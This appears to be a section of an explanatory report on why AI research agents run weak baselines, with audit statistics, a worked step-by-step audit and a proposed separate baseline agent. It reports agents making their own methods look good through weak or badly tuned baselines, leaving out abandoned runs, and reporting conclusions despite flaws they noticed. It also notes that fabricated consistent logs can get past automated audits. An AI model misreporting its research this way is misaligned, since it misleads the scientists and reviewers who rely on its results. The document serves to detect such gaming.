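These results help explain why research agents' baselines are often weak. Lack of ability can't be the whole reason, at least for ordinary prediction tasks, because a recent model given only that task can usually build a strong baseline in half an hour. A research agent's job is to make its new method look good, and a strong baseline makes that harder.

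The evidence is indirect, though, because Ellington and colleagues did not also ask Claude Opus 5 to invent a method and supply its own baseline. We don't know whether it would have built a worse one. Building any good simple model is also easier than getting the code for a particular competing method to work. Lee and colleagues found that even the stronger agents, given the original code, often failed to meet scientists' requirements for reproducing a baseline. The agent's goal therefore seems to explain missing simple methods better than it explains badly run complicated ones.

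### What an auditor can learn from the logs

An auditor who can't re-run an experiment can still look for faults in the paper and the records. In the audit by Luo and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite, accuracy rose from 53.7% with the paper alone to 81.5% with the logs and code. Half of the projects contained the fault, so accuracy with the paper alone was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

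The auditor was a language model that received a description of the task, the paper and a set of rules for detecting one fault. The faults were unsuitable benchmarks, leaked test data, misleading metrics, results chosen after the fact, and undisclosed changes to the data. Some of these were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers planted examples by altering code and logs. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Luo and colleagues also caution that their auditor follows rules written for these faults and isn't a general checker of research.

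The false alarm rate is clearer from an earlier version of the experiment, which covered four of the five faults. With the paper alone, the auditor flagged 47.0% of the faulty projects and 44.3% of the clean ones. With the logs and code, it flagged 78.3% of the faulty projects and 30.0% of the clean ones.

At those rates, if 10 out of 100 papers had a fault, the auditor would catch about 8 of them but also flag 27 of the 90 clean papers, so only 23% of its flags would be correct. If half of the papers had the fault, 72% of the flags would be correct. The later auditor was more accurate overall, so it would probably do better. But a flag from such an auditor is only a reason to run another experiment, because it doesn't establish that the paper has the fault.

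Weak baselines were not among the five faults. Logs should help auditors find some weak baselines, because they record how many configurations the agent tried, which settings it used and what warnings appeared. But logs don't include methods that nobody ran, so an auditor has to know that boosted trees belong in the comparison to notice that they are missing.

Logs can also be false. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated checks on code, results and data written by language models, reports that someone could get past such checks by fabricating consistent results. Re-running the code on the original data is a stronger check, because it produces new numbers.

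Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require full logs and code with every paper produced by an AI scientist system. They acknowledge practical obstacles, including storage and proprietary systems.

### Auditing a comparison step by step

An audit can start with checks that need only reading and leave compute-heavy runs until later. The resource estimates below are rough and assume a prediction task of moderate size.

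| Step | Cost | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| List the obvious rivals | An hour or two of reading | A weak or outdated baseline, or a missing one |
| Compare each baseline's score with its published value | Minutes, or a day if someone has to trace a difference | A bug, a wrong setting or an old version |
| Count the trials on each side | Minutes with full logs, often impossible without them | Unequal tuning |
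| Re-run the baseline at a matched budget | About as much compute as the new method's search | A lead that came from tuning |
| Add a simple baseline | About half an hour on ordinary processors | A problem that didn't need the new method |
| Recompute the gain | A few repeat runs | A lead too small to distinguish from luck |

Suppose an agent reports a new neural network that predicts machine failures from a table of sensor readings. Its accuracy is 88.0%, compared with 85.0% for an existing network, and one training run takes 20 minutes on a GPU.

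The auditor should list the competing methods before reading the results, because seeing a paper's baselines can make it easy to forget others. In the REFORMS reporting checklist, Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to justify that their baselines are appropriate, so a paper that follows it should explain the choice. The auditor can also use past research to decide which simple methods to expect. Ellington and colleagues cite a study in which one-layer linear models outperformed Transformers at long-term forecasting on nine datasets, and a benchmark of 45 tabular datasets in which tree-based methods beat neural networks on medium-sized data. Boosted trees are one such tree-based method, and they are missing from this example.

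The existing network's original paper reports 86.2% on the same data, 1.2 points more than the agent got for it. The auditor finds in the code that the agent did not put the sensor readings on a common scale. With scaling added, the network scores 86.3%. Even if the two scores had matched at the start, the baseline could still have been weak, because a published score may itself be too low, as with the film-rating baselines that Rendle and colleagues improved.

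Next, the auditor counts the trials. The logs show 40 versions of the new network and one run of the old one. The count should include abandoned versions and repeated runs, which Owen and Bye found that agents don't always mention. ResearchGym makes such counts easier by recording every command and code change.

In the matched re-run, the old network also gets 40 configurations, which takes about 13 hours on one GPU. Its best score is 87.2%. The re-run should come after the repair, because a search on faulty code may pick settings that partly compensate for the bug and work poorly once it is fixed.

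If 40 runs are too many, the auditor can try ten configurations of the old network and apply the formula for the expected best of n trials to the new network's 40 logged scores, to estimate what it would have scored with ten. The estimate will be rough, because the formula assumes random draws and an agent's later attempts usually build on earlier ones.

The auditor then adds boosted trees, which score 87.6% after half an hour of tuning. An auditor with little compute could do this before the matched re-run. If the trees had scored 89%, the claim would have failed without the 13 hours of training.

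Finally, the auditor recomputes the gain. Of the reported 3.0 points, 1.3 came from the scaling mistake and 0.9 from unequal tuning. The new network leads the old one by the remaining 0.8, and it leads the trees by only 0.4. To check whether that last lead is real, the auditor runs both methods five times with new random seeds. If each method's scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error of the difference is

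0.4 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.25

A lead of 0.4 is only 1.6 times that, so luck could explain it. The new runs may also shrink the lead, because 88.0% was the best of 40 attempts. The auditor could fairly report that the new network seems slightly better than a well-tuned older one, and that nobody has shown it to be better than boosted trees.

For a large language model, the matched re-run could cost far more than most auditors can spend. The reading and counting would still cost little, and would help an auditor judge how far to trust the claimed gain. An auditor can also repeat the comparison on a smaller model, though the results may not carry over to the larger one, as the tests of newer optimizers against AdamW showed.

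### A separate agent for the baseline

An audit finds a weak baseline after the work is done. Another option is to run two agents from the start, one to develop the new method and one to make the baseline as strong as possible. The second agent would have an incentive to strengthen the baseline that the first lacks. The AlgoPerf optimizer competition gives people a similar incentive.

None of the studies described here has tested such a pair of agents, but several have tested parts of the idea. Ellington and colleagues showed that a model working only on the baseline usually builds a strong one. The model did nearly as well without any text from the paper, so a baseline agent could work without knowing what the research agent is trying. This would keep it from copying the new idea into the baseline and making the comparison meaningless.

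Outside criticism can also lead an agent to correct itself, as it did in the personality experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. But the agents studied by Fei and colleagues usually reported their conclusions even when they noticed serious flaws, so a baseline agent would need some authority. For example, the scaffold could take the baseline's score directly from the baseline agent, so that the research agent couldn't leave it out or replace it with a lower one.

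The baseline agent might cheat as well. If it is rewarded for a high baseline score, it has the same reasons to choose settings by looking at the test data, and the inflated score would make a good new method look useless. Both agents should therefore work under the same rules, with equal compute, complete logs and a final test set that neither can see. The baseline agent should also use only existing methods, because if it wins with a new one, the comparison no longer shows what was possible before.

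Neither agent's own estimate of its performance should count as the final score. In the experiments by Ellington and colleagues, the model's score on its own validation data was higher than its test score in 102 of 153 attempts. Validation scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the best validation score for each task gave an average strength of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a typical attempt and 0.93 for the attempt with the best test score.

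Five 30-minute attempts would take at most two and a half hours of running time on ordinary processors, a small fraction of the six days that Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent. That would be enough to add a simple baseline to many prediction papers. But getting a complex competing method to run properly, and tuning it as thoroughly as the new method, could double the project's compute.
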